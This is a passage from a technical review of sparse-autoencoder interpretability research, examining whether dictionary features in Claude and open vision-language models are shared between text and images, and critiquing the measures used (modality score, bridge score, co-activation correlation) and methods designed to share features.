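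Templeton and colleagues drew their text examples from large public datasets and included random samples at several levels of activation. They picked the image examples by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, and had an interface for finding images that strongly activated a given feature. These examples can show that some features respond to both text and images, but not how many do. Templeton and colleagues write that "many" do, but give no count. Anthropic later published a count of this kind for features shared between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's summary of the paper makes a broader claim than the paper itself. It lists features for cities, people, chemical elements, scientific fields and programming syntax, then calls "these features" multimodal without qualification.

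The size of the dictionary makes a count more important. If one live feature in 100,000 matched a picture by accident, the largest dictionary would contain about 120 accidental matches, more than enough to supply a paper with striking examples. The ranking for the bridge photograph is better evidence because it starts from the picture rather than from a feature chosen in advance, but it covers only one photograph.

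The rate of false positives on images is also unknown. The researchers show images that produce high and low activations for four features, including the bridge feature, but they didn't grade a random sample of images, so a reader can't tell how often the bridge feature is active on other red bridges or on foggy coastlines. They also don't report what share of photographs of the bridge activate the feature. They found this property, which they call sensitivity, hard to measure even for text.

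Other features are missing because the dictionary was trained only on text. Training changes a dictionary entry only if the change helps reconstruct text activations more accurately or represent them more sparsely. A direction for something that never arises in text, such as a visual token's position within the picture, does neither, so training on text does not push the dictionary to learn it.

In the three dictionaries, a concept's chance of getting its own feature depended on how often it occurred in the training text. The chance was 50% when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, which is roughly one mention per 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. Things that people often photograph but seldom write about could fall below this threshold. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features in the largest dictionary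 for only about 60% of them.

The method can therefore find what pictures share with text but can't measure what they don't share. The researchers could have estimated this roughly by computing how much of the variance in Sonnet's activations the dictionaries explain for images alone, but they give no such figure. A very low value would suggest that most of what Sonnet represents about a picture lies outside the features it uses for text.

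### What a feature's strongest examples hide

The bridge feature is named after the inputs that activate it most strongly. Critics object that such a name describes only a feature's strongest activations. Scaling Monosemanticity provides some support for this objection. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, graded about 1,000 pieces of text that activate the feature, from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Texts with strong activations all fitted the name well, but the fit worsened as activation fell. On one critic's reading of the published grades, the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge.

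Weak activations can be meaningful. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. A feature for transport infrastructure (trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes) is weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for a part. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. They also suggest that the sparse autoencoder might separate features imperfectly, that feature directions not quite at right angles might interfere with each other, or that their interpretation of a feature might be slightly wrong.

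They also argue that the largest activations affect behaviour most, and that rounding weak activations to zero can make features more specific without much harm to the reconstruction. This makes it reasonable to use the name to describe strong activations, but it doesn't show what weak activations do. A circuit that combines several features could well depend on them.

How active a feature is can also be a poor guide to how much it affects the model's answer. The researchers measured this effect by *ablating* features, setting each to zero in turn and recording the change in the output. One prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The five features with the largest effect on the answer "Sacramento" were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which are sensible steps towards it. But the Lakers feature was only the 70th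 most active on the prompt, and the California feature the 97th. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and its effect was about 0.12.

The paper's evidence about photographs consists entirely of activations. If activation is as poor a guide for pictures as it was for these two prompts, the features that activate most strongly on a photograph may not be the ones Sonnet uses to answer questions about it. A direct test would be to give Sonnet a photograph of Bryant, ask the same question and ablate the same features. This would also show whether the intermediate steps are the same for text and images.

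### Drawings made of text

Some pictures reach a language model as text. ASCII art forms a picture from typed characters, and SVG code describes a drawing as a list of shapes with positions, sizes and colours. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) looked for features that respond both to such drawings and to prose. Their work appeared in *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's series of informal notes. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results in the series like preliminary experiments that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

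Researchers had Claude draw smiley faces in ASCII art and SVG code, then removed any comments that could reveal the subject. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature was active on the eyes of both faces and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. The character "@" didn't activate the feature alone, but did when the lines before it had begun to outline a head. In SVG, one circle for the face provided enough context. When the researchers moved the eyes before the rest of the drawing, the feature was no longer active on them. This makes sense because the model reads from beginning to end and can't use what comes later.

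A drawing of a dog produced similar results in a base version of the more advanced Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's features for eyes, nose and mouth were active on the right parts of the code, and also on the ASCII face. When the researchers moved the curves of the mouth and tail away from the eyes, the mouth feature became most active on the dog's collar instead, a red rounded rectangle. In a dog drawn by a person, no nose feature was active until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes in the code. The features seem to depend on both the shape and what the model predicts at that point in a drawing.

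Tarng and colleagues then steered the Sonnet model while it drew. They chose features that were active on plain sentences about a smile, an eye or a cat, gave the model the code for a smiley face and asked for a similar drawing. Pushing a "say smile" feature in the negative direction produced a frown, and an intermediate strength produced a straight mouth. A "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. So features found in prose changed a drawing in the expected way. Templeton and colleagues didn't test this kind of transfer with photographs.

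The features that steered best were those that make the model more likely to produce a word, not those that respond to the concept in the input. The features that are active on a smile may therefore differ from those that help draw one. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) later reported in *Circuits Updates* that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. The 2025 note gives selected cases without success rates and doesn't examine how the features become active.

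Tarng and colleagues call their features "cross-modal", but in the sense used here ASCII art, SVG and prose all belong to one modality, text. All three enter the model as tokens from the same vocabulary, without a vision encoder or adapter, so there's no gap between text and visual tokens to overcome. Training data may also contain SVG code next to a description of what it draws. In these respects, drawings made of text are an easier test than photographs.

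The drawings are harder in another respect. A vision encoder, especially one trained on captions, may already have recognised an eye before the language model receives the picture. With SVG code, the model's own layers have to work out from coordinates that a small circle is an eye. The drawings are therefore good evidence that a feature can represent a concept abstractly, but they can't show that the same feature responds to pixels. Rendering the SVG face as an image and giving it to the same model would test whether the feature responds to both forms. Neither Templeton and colleagues nor Tarng and colleagues report doing this.

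A search found no 2026 report of features that respond to photographs in a production model, though one may exist. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic relay of Anthropic's interpretability feed, lists six posts between April and July 2026, on subjects such as emotion concepts and attention heads. None of their titles or summaries mentions images. The public evidence from Claude thus still comes mainly from hand-picked pictures and a model released in March 2024. Anthropic hasn't published Sonnet's size, and the paper doesn't describe how the model turns an image into vectors, so outsiders can't determine whether the vision encoder or the language model is the reason the same features respond to words and photographs. Researchers can determine this in open models, and several groups have trained SAEs on the activations that images produce in them.

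## Sparse autoencoders trained on open vision-language models

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on text, so the dictionaries could miss features that only images activate. With an open vision-language model, researchers can train a dictionary on the model's activations from images. Four studies published between 2024 and 2026 did this in different ways, which affects what each can show about features shared between text and images.

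### Which positions the dictionary learns from

To train an SAE on a VLM, researchers give the model pictures with accompanying text and record the residual-stream vector at each position after a chosen layer. Each vector is one training example, and the VLM's weights stay fixed. The SAE works much as it does for text. Some of the studies use a variant called TopK, which keeps the $k$ most active features at each position and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalizing feature activity.

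Researchers can train the dictionary on visual tokens, text tokens or both. Text tokens that follow a picture also contain visual information, because attention has moved information from the picture into them. A picture may take up 576 positions and a short question perhaps 15, so if training uses every position, about 97% of the examples would be visual. The loss is an average over examples, so training would then favour entries that help to rebuild visual tokens. The ratio of visual to text tokens could therefore change how many shared features a researcher finds, but none of the four studies reports this ratio.

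Zhang, Shen and colleagues (*Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the data that developers had used to fine-tune the VLM, in the same format. Lou, Li and colleagues (*SAE-V*, 2025) used web documents that mix text and pictures. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, 2025) recorded activations while the VLM captioned photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, 2026) used 50,000 picture-question pairs and trained their main dictionaries only on the text tokens.

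| Study | Model | Layer | Features in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 25 | 131,072 |
| Lou and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 16 | 65,536 |
| Lou and colleagues | Chameleon-7B | 8 | 131,072 |
| Olson and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5 | A middle layer | Not stated |
| Batra and colleagues | LLaVA-MORE | All | About 32,000 per layer |
| Batra and colleagues | PaliGemma 2 | All | 16,384 per layer |
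| Batra and colleagues | InternVL3.5-2B | All | 32,768 per layer |

In both of Lou and colleagues' models, only around 30,000 features were ever active during training, so the dictionary sizes can be misleading. This matters for Lee and colleagues' argument that small dictionaries merge text and image directions, because entries that are never active can't hold separate directions.

### Features labelled from pictures

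A dictionary of 131,072 features is too large for people to label by hand, so Zhang and colleagues used a larger VLM, LLaVA-OV-72B, to label them. For each feature, they found the five pictures, out of about 46,700, where its average activity was highest. They blacked out the patches where the feature was weak and prompted the larger model to describe what the remaining regions had in common. A small language model then shortened the answer to a label such as "train tracks".

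To check a label, they had a segmentation tool outline whatever the label named in the same pictures. If $A$ is the area where the feature is active and $S$ is the outlined area, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap S|}{|A \cup S|}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Across a subset of 5,000 features, the average was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen pictures. GPT-4o judged 89% of a sample of labels consistent with the active regions, and human experts 75% of a smaller sample. But the five pictures that produced a label are also the ones that test it, so the scores can't reveal whether the label fits the feature's activity on other pictures.

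The labels come only from pictures, so they don't show whether a feature responds to words. The evidence connecting these features to language comes from steering. One feature was active on pictures of people eating and on the written word "hungry" in an image. When the researchers clamped it to a high value and, without mentioning food, asked for a story about Alice and Bob, the model wrote about a greedy man who cared only for money. Clamping a feature for chairs produced a story about a chairman, which suggests that the feature is tied to the English word "chair" at least as much as to the piece of furniture.

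These are selected examples, and a more systematic test was much less successful. Zhang and colleagues gave the model a plain white image, asked what was in it, and clamped each of 100 object-labeled features in turn. Only 11 changed the answer. The researchers suggest that the other 89 may need a different prompt or clamping strength, or that other features may suppress their effect. Still, for most of the object features they tried, there is no evidence that the direction found in images influences the words the model writes.

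### Comparing a word's features with a picture's

Olson and colleagues compared the features active in LLaVA 1.5 for text and for images. They asked the model to define something, for example "What is a clock?", without an image and recorded which features were active. They then gave it a picture of the same kind of object, asked for a description without naming the object, and recorded the active features again. For nearly all the classes they examined, the most active 1% of features in the two cases overlapped substantially.

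But the second set of features comes from the model's written response, not from the visual tokens. Given a picture of a clock, LLaVA will probably write the word "clock", and it processes that word like any other text. The test therefore compares two pieces of text about clocks. A model that could name the object in the picture could show the same overlap even if its visual tokens shared no features with text.

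Some of the overlap may have nothing to do with clocks. Both conditions produce explanatory English prose, so features for punctuation or for the style of an assistant's answers could be active in both. Comparing the definition of a clock with the description of a whale would help estimate how much this matters, but Olson and colleagues report no mismatched pairs. They call the overlap a qualitative observation that needs validation. Recording features at the visual tokens, or at the last token of the prompt before the model has written anything, would keep the response from affecting the comparison.

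Lou and colleagues did use visual tokens. For each feature, they took the five text tokens and the five visual tokens on which it was most active in a sample of 1,000 examples, paired them by rank and averaged their cosine similarity:

$$\omega_f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\mathbf{t}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_i}{\|\mathbf{t}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{v}_i\|}, \qquad K=5$$

Here $\mathbf{t}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the full residual-stream vectors of the $i$-th text and visual token. The result is the feature's *cross-modal weight*.

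The cross-modal weight measures how close the tokens are, not whether they share the feature. In the toy model with a two-number residual stream, the unit that responds to the bridge in both modalities would have a cross-modal weight of −0.92. So a low weight may just reflect a large modality gap.

The researchers selected training data by adding up the cross-modal weights of each example's active features and keeping the highest-scoring examples. With the best 20% of one dataset, LLaVA-NeXT reached 108% of the score it achieved after training on all of it. But choosing the examples with the most active features of any kind also generally beat choosing at random. Similarly, when the researchers kept only a quarter of the patches in ImageNet pictures, classification accuracy stayed close to 70% whether they chose patches by cross-modal weight or by the number of active features. The filter's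 success is therefore weak evidence that shared features matter more than others.

### Starting from the language model's own dictionary

Batra and colleagues developed MMDiff to separate features that the language model already had from features that multimodal training changed, which none of the designs above does. It compares a dictionary of the base language model with a version of that dictionary adapted to the VLM. They used features from this comparison to study spatial reasoning, unsafe responses and reading text in images.

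One approach takes an SAE that other researchers trained on the base model's text activations and continues training it on the VLM's activations. Each feature in the new SAE should therefore still correspond to the feature with the same number in the old one. Only text tokens count towards the loss. When visual tokens were also included, features in the early layers moved much further from their old directions, which makes it harder to match old and new features.

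The next step is to look for features that have changed. Let $\mathbf{d}_f^{\mathrm{LM}}$ and $\mathbf{d}_f^{\mathrm{VLM}}$ be the direction of feature $f$ before and after the adaptation, and let $h_f$ be its activity in the adapted dictionary. The two measures are

$$c_f = \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_f^{\mathrm{LM}},\,\mathbf{d}_f^{\mathrm{VLM}}\big), \qquad E_v(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{vision}}\big[h_f^2\big]$$

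where the average is over visual question answering. A feature counts as *adapted* if $c_f$ is in the lowest quarter and $E_v$, its "visual energy", is above a small threshold. About 5% of features in LLaVA-MORE, 13% in InternVL3.5-2B and 20% in PaliGemma 2 meet both conditions.

These percentages don't measure how much multimodal training changed the features, because a quarter of them always fall in the lowest quarter, however small the changes. In PaliGemma 2, the cut-off was a cosine of 0.881, an angle of about 28 degrees. Some features differed almost as much between training runs by chance. When the researchers repeated the training for eight layers with a different random seed, about 16% of features had a cosine below 0.9 between the two runs. The ten spatial features they studied most closely were more stable, with an average cosine of 0.98.

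A separate analysis of PaliGemma 2 gives a better estimate by comparing every feature in the new dictionary with all those in the old one. The researchers classified 96.4% of features as preserved, 3.4% (14,295 features) as rotated but still matching the old feature with the same number, and 0.2% as new. No feature had moved to a different number. Lou and colleagues found similar stability using a different measure. A text SAE trained on LLaVA-NeXT had almost the same reconstruction loss as one trained on its base model, Mistral-7B.

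The 96.4% figure may overstate the stability. Nearly half of the features had no visual energy, and if they were also inactive during SAE training, they would have changed little. The loss also left out visual tokens, so the figure mainly reflects how the model represents text that follows a picture, not how it represents the picture itself.

To find features for a particular task, such as answering questions about position, Batra and colleagues looked for adapted features that were active on more tokens in those questions than in general questions about pictures. They then replaced the questions with neutral prompts such as "Describe how the items are arranged" and dropped features that were no longer active, since those might have been responding to words like "left". About 60% of the spatial candidates passed. In PaliGemma 2, this left about 1,400 spatial features.

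The researchers describe the adapted features as preferring visual input, but their threshold requires only some activity during visual question answering. They therefore also tested whether the features they reported depend on the picture, by replacing it with a plain grey one and keeping the text the same. Average activation in PaliGemma 2 fell by 37% for features that respond to text in images, 22% for safety features and 8% for spatial features, so most of the activation remained without the original picture.

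### What happens when these features are removed

To test whether the model uses a feature, Batra and colleagues removed its direction from the activations. If $\mathbf{v}_f$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, each activation $\mathbf{y}$ becomes

$$\mathbf{y} - (\mathbf{y}\cdot\mathbf{v}_f)\,\mathbf{v}_f$$

They removed features this way one at a time, in every layer but only at text tokens. The table gives the average change in percentage points for the features with the largest reported effects and for random features.

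| Features removed | Model | Number tested | Change on the target task | Largest change on general visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | LLaVA-MORE | 10 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Spatial | PaliGemma 2 | 10 | −12.3 | 1.0 |
| Spatial | InternVL3.5-2B | 8 | −14.6 | 1.5 |
| Text in images | PaliGemma 2 | 5 | −16.9 | 1.6 |
| Unsafe content | PaliGemma 2 | 6 | −24.0 (successful attacks) | 0.9 |
| Random | PaliGemma 2 | 10 | −0.5 (spatial task) | 0.7 |

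The effects are large and specific, but the comparison with random features favors the selected ones. The spatial features are the top performers from hundreds of candidates, and each is scored on the kind of example that activates it most. The safety results include a fairer figure, an average across all 1,061 candidates, which shows that removing a feature lowered the success rate of attacks by 9.7 points. A minority of the safety candidates made the model's output collapse instead of making it refuse, and the researchers had to filter these out afterwards.

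Selecting only features that have rotated seems to help. Without this requirement, removing the selected features lowered spatial accuracy by about 15 points and general accuracy by about 25, so the method was picking features the model uses for almost every task. A dictionary trained from scratch on LLaVA-MORE did worse still. Its ten top-ranked spatial features were active on every test example, and removing them had no effect on spatial accuracy.

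Adding a feature's direction had a smaller effect than removing it. In a base version of PaliGemma 2, adding a single feature's direction improved spatial accuracy by 2.6 points. A standard steering method, which adds the average difference between activations on positive and negative examples, improved it by 9.0 points when applied at one layer and 10.8 at several. Combining the several-layer version with the feature's direction raised the gain to 12.6 points.

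All the reported removal tests use pictures, so they show that directions in text tokens help the model answer questions about images, but not whether the same directions help when the scene is described in words. If removing the "left of" feature also made the model's answers about a written description of a table setting worse, that would be evidence that text and images share the feature. If those answers didn't change, multimodal training may have turned the feature into something used mainly for pictures.

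### What training on pictures adds

Lou and colleagues trained both kinds of dictionary on the same models, which makes theirs the most direct comparison. On the VLMs, the multimodal dictionary's reconstruction loss was 38% of the text dictionary's. In Chameleon, the early-fusion model, the text dictionary failed. It had nearly 25,000 features active on an average token, compared with 50 for the multimodal one, and its reconstruction was worse than replacing every activation with zeros.

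This failure doesn't rule out shared features. A constant offset on every visual token, like the one in the toy model, could ruin a text dictionary's reconstruction even if concepts had the same directions in both modalities. Images also don't explain the whole difference between the two dictionaries. The multimodal dictionary had about half the text dictionary's loss on the base language model too, and the two were trained on different text as well as different modalities.

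Training on pictures can also produce features for properties that rarely come up in text. Zhang and colleagues found many features for colour, shape and texture, some of them active on most pictures. On a photograph of a joyful scene, the feature for happiness was only the 78th most active, and many of the features above it were for low-level properties like these. The researchers therefore skipped some of the most active features when looking for emotions.

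Training on both modalities gives wider coverage but makes shared features harder to interpret, because the autoencoder can merge the directions for a word and a picture or give them separate entries. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that keeps the text dictionary and aligns LLaVA's visual tokens with it, so any match between those tokens and text features partly reflects the alignment. Researchers who train on both modalities need to measure how much of each feature's activation comes from images and how much from text.

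## Measuring how far a dictionary feature is tied to one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, proposed the *modality score* to measure how far a feature is tied to one modality. They applied it to four embedding models (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2), which turn a whole picture or a whole caption into a single vector. Such models are convenient for this research because a captioned photograph gives exactly one image vector and one text vector to compare. CLIP and SigLIP are *contrastive* models, meaning that training pulls the vectors of a matching picture and caption together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

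### The modality score and what it misses

Take a dictionary that researchers have trained on both image and text vectors, and let $z_i$ be the activity of feature $i$. Its modality score is

$$m_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

A feature with a mean activation of 0.6 on images and 0.2 on text scores $0.6/(0.6+0.2) = 0.75$. A score of 1 means that only images activate the feature, 0 means that only text does, and 0.5 means that both activate it equally.

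The exact number depends on how researchers average the activations. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) compares mean squared activations instead. If the feature in the example had the same activation on every image and the same on every text, the result would be $0.36/0.40 = 0.9$. An average also doesn't show how often a feature is active. A mean of 0.2 on text could come from weak activity on every caption or from strong activity on one caption in fifty.

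A more serious problem is that the score doesn't measure what the feature responds to. A feature that is active on pictures of dogs and on captions about trains can score 0.5, just like one that responds to dogs in both modalities. The score can also make a model's text and image features look more separate than they are. If one feature responds to pictures of dogs and another to captions about dogs, they score 1 and 0, even if they are always active on matching images and captions.

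### Measures that compare content

Papadimitriou and colleagues' *bridge score* looks for such pairs. For feature $i$ on the image side and feature $j$ on the text side, it is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)$$

where the average is over matching pictures and captions, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ are the features' directions, scaled to length 1. The score is high when the features are active together and point in similar directions. One image feature often has several such partners. A feature for pictures of surfboards, for example, is linked to a whole cluster of features for related descriptions.

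The bridge score is biased towards features that are active often. If two baseball features are both active at strength 1 on the same 10% of pairs and inactive on the rest, their average product is 0.1. Two unrelated features that are each active at strength 1 on half of all inputs will both be active on a quarter of the pairs by chance, so their average product is 0.25. If the cosine similarities are equal, the unrelated features get the higher bridge score.

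The *co-activation correlation* that Lee and colleagues use avoids this:

$$c_{ij} = \mathrm{Corr}\big(z_i^{\text{image}},\,z_j^{\text{text}}\big)$$

The measure is 1 for the two baseball features and 0 for the unrelated ones. It does not use the features' directions, so researchers can find matching features first and then check whether their directions agree.

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, score single features instead of pairs. For their *multimodal monosemanticity score* (MMS), they find all the images $a$ and all the texts $b$ that activate a feature, and use a different embedding model to compute the cosine similarity $S_{ab}$ of each image with each text. The score is the average similarity, weighted by how strongly both inputs activate the feature:

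$$\mathrm{MMS}_i = \frac{\sum_{a,b} z_i(a)\,z_i(b)\,S_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} z_i(a)\,z_i(b)}$$

The score is zero if the feature is never active in one of the modalities. The method doesn't need matching image-text pairs, but it depends on the second embedding model. That model is another version of CLIP, which presumably has a modality gap of its own, so even a good feature may get a lower score between images and text than among images alone. The score is therefore more useful for comparing dictionaries than as an absolute measure.

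The table shows how the measures treat three cases.

| Measure | One feature for dogs in both modalities | One feature for pictures of dogs and captions about trains | Separate features for dogs in pictures and in captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality score | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Bridge score | High for the feature with itself | Near 0 for the feature with itself | High for the pair if their directions are similar |
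| Co-activation correlation | High for the feature with itself | Near 0 for the feature with itself | High for the pair |
| MMS | High | Low | 0 for each |

### How divided the dictionaries are

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained their dictionaries on 600,000 vectors from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. In all four models, the modality scores clustered at 0 and 1. Weighting each feature by its mean activation sharpened the division, and almost all the activation was in features that respond to only one modality.

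The proportion of images in the training data doesn't seem to explain this. When the researchers varied the mix from five images per text to five texts per image, they found different numbers of image features and text features, but the most active features stayed much the same.

Kaushik and colleagues define a split dictionary more strictly, as one in which no feature is ever active for both modalities. Their results show that real dictionaries aren't split in this sense. When they trained a standard SAE on CLIP's vectors for COCO, 8,134 features were active at least once in the test, and 5,364 of those (66%) were active on at least one image and at least one caption. On another collection of captioned images, the share was 46% for SigLIP2 and 82% for AIMv2.

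These percentages seem to conflict with Papadimitriou and colleagues' finding that almost all features belong to one modality. The two groups used different SAE variants, but the difference in measures alone could explain much of the disagreement. A feature that is active on a thousand images and a single caption counts as active in both modalities, but its modality score is 0.999 if it activates equally strongly on each of those inputs and the dataset has as many captions as images. It's therefore best to treat "split" as a matter of degree and to measure how much a feature activates in each modality.

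### Why a standard autoencoder splits a concept

Lee and colleagues' argument about dictionary size implies that a large enough SAE gives a concept separate entries if its image and text directions differ. They call this difference *cross-modal feature heterogeneity*. The cosine distance between the baseball features in CLIP is 0.42 (one minus their cosine similarity of 0.58), and the distance between a pair of features that respond to policemen is 0.50.

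To see the cost of sharing an entry, let $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ be the concept's directions in images and text, both of length 1, with cosine similarity $s$. The best single direction for both lies midway between them:

$$\mathbf{m} = \frac{\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}\|}, \qquad (\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{m})^2 = \frac{1+s}{2}$$

The entry explains $(1+s)/2$ of the squared length of each vector, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, and leaves $(1-s)/2$ unexplained. Two separate entries leave nothing unexplained. With a single entry, the unexplained share is 21% for baseball, where $s = 0.58$, and 25% for policemen.

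The sparsity limit doesn't discourage separate entries for the same concept in pictures and text, because it restricts how many features are active on one input. A picture of a baseball game needs one baseball feature whether or not captions use another. The only drawback of a second entry is that it takes up a place in the dictionary. Lee and colleagues' analysis shows that when places are scarce, the autoencoder groups directions by how well one entry can represent them, not by meaning. A small dictionary could therefore combine "baseball" in pictures with a different concept in text that has a nearby direction.

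Some of the measured distance may come from randomness in training, since the two features belong to separate dictionaries. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five dictionaries on the same SigLIP2 vectors with different random seeds, matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.16, a distance of 0.84. Among the 512 most active features, which account for about 99% of activation, the similarity was 0.92, a distance of 0.08. Training noise would therefore usually produce a distance much smaller than 0.42 for a very active feature, but not for a rare one. The distance between matching features in two dictionaries trained on the same images would be a useful baseline.

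Lee and colleagues also show that, in their mathematical model, a modality gap implies that shared concepts have different directions in text and images. However, the model assumes that a picture and its caption have exactly the same active features, which rules out a feature that just marks an input as a picture. Any constant offset between the modalities must then appear as a difference between the directions of shared concepts. In the toy model with a two-number residual stream, by contrast, the gap comes entirely from the offset, and the bridge has the same direction in both modalities.

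Papadimitriou and colleagues describe another way a dictionary can split by modality, even without separate directions for images and text. They used each feature's direction to classify vectors as image or text. Many directions did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, even though the features were active in only one modality. Their explanation is that an SAE keeps only the highest-scoring features, so a small advantage for one modality can determine which inputs activate a feature.

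In the toy model, the word "bridge" is (1, 5) and a patch of the bridge is (1, −5). A feature whose encoder row is (1, 0.02) scores 1.1 on the word and 0.9 on the patch. If a feature must score at least 1 to be kept, this one is active only for the word, even though its encoder row is almost at right angles to the offset between the two modalities. So a split dictionary alone is not evidence that the model represents the concept differently in text and images.

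### Dictionaries designed to share features

A standard SAE scores all its features against the original vector at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, instead used *matching pursuit*, an older algorithm that selects features one at a time. It finds the dictionary entry that best matches the vector, subtracts that entry's contribution and repeats the search on the remainder.

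If a dictionary for the toy model has the entries (0, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 0), matching pursuit first removes the offset, which is 5 for the word and −5 for the patch. This leaves (1, 0) in both cases, so matching pursuit then selects the same bridge feature for both. Costa and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in real models. On CLIP's vectors for COCO, their features' modality scores were spread much more evenly between 0 and 1 than those of standard SAEs, though they show this only in a chart, without giving the numbers.

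Dhimoïla and colleagues' results are less favourable to matching pursuit. For matching pictures and captions, they divided the similarity that comes from features active in both modalities by the similarity that comes from single-modality features. On CLIP, this ratio was 0.33 for matching pursuit and 1.98 for a TopK autoencoder. With a larger dictionary and more active features per input, the ratios were 1.13 and 1.77. Matching pursuit may therefore produce more features with intermediate modality scores without making them more important for matching pictures to captions. The two groups also used different data, which could explain part of the disagreement.

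Kaushik and colleagues changed the training loss. For a matching picture and text with activities $z_i$ and $w_i$, they added a *group-sparse* penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gs}} = \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

If the picture and the text activate different features, each at strength 1, the penalty is $1+1=2$. If they both activate the same feature at strength 1, the penalty is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The full version of the method also hides the same random set of features from the picture and the text at each training step, so that both have to be represented with the remaining features.

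On CLIP's vectors for COCO, the full method raised the share of active features that respond to at least one input of each modality from 66% to 85%. The researchers also used the feature activities to classify ImageNet photographs, assigning each one to the class whose written description had the most similar activities. This works only if pictures and text activate some of the same features. Accuracy was 30% with a standard SAE, 37% with the full method, and 69% with the original CLIP vectors. The penalty and the hiding may not account for all of the improvement, because the method also learns a separate offset for each modality, which could remove part of the modality gap.

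Dhimoïla and colleagues combined matching pursuit with an *alignment penalty*. They start from the Iso-Energy Assumption, which is that a truly shared concept has the same mean squared activation in images and text. In practice, their loss rewards matching inputs for having similar feature activities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{n=1}^{b}\mathbf{z}_n^{\text{image}}\cdot\mathbf{z}_n^{\text{text}}$$

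Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ is the ordinary loss, $b$ is the number of pairs in a training batch, $\mathbf{z}_n$ is the vector of activities for one input, scaled to length 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the reward.

With $\beta$ at about 0.0001, the ratio for CLIP rose from 0.33 to 4.23, while the explained variance fell only from 86% to 84%. The paper describes the increase as more than tenfold across models, but its table shows this only for CLIP, and the ratio in the other five models rose by factors of 1.6 to 3.9. In the larger CLIP dictionary, the aligned autoencoder reached a ratio of 2.69, no better than the 2.71 of the standard variant that Papadimitriou and colleagues had used.

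Lee and colleagues keep separate dictionaries for images and text, so the two modalities don't have to share directions. They then renumber the text features to maximize the total co-activation correlation between image and text features with the same number. They compared this method with the two penalties on CLIP, using the same total number of SAE parameters for each. In the table, "retrieval" is how often the right COCO caption ranked first for a picture, and "classification" is accuracy on ImageNet.

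| Method | Reconstruction error on COCO | Retrieval | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard dictionary | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| With alignment penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| With group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate dictionaries, before matching | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate dictionaries, after matching | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

The near-zero scores before matching are expected, because the numbering of features in separate dictionaries is arbitrary. Matching the features afterwards gave the best retrieval without making reconstruction worse, although the group-sparse penalty was slightly better for classification. The result for the alignment penalty is uncertain, because it varied considerably between runs and because Lee and colleagues, unlike Dhimoïla and colleagues, didn't combine the penalty with matching pursuit.

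### Do these methods find shared features or create them?

Shared features are easy to create. Kaushik and colleagues prove that if matching pictures and texts have similar enough vectors, any split dictionary can be extended into one where every pair has an active feature in common. Their proof rewrites a text entry as a multiple of an image entry plus a remainder. With the CLIP figures for baseball, the text direction becomes 0.58 times the image direction plus 0.81 times a new direction at right angles to it. Pictures and captions now share a baseball feature, but the model hasn't changed. The proof may need a new entry for every training pair, so it isn't a practical method, but it shows that one shared entry is weak evidence of a common direction.

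Penalties can create sharing in a similar way. Lee and colleagues analysed the alignment penalty for a single concept and found a threshold. If its strength is below

$$\lambda^* = \frac{2(1-s)}{1+s}$$

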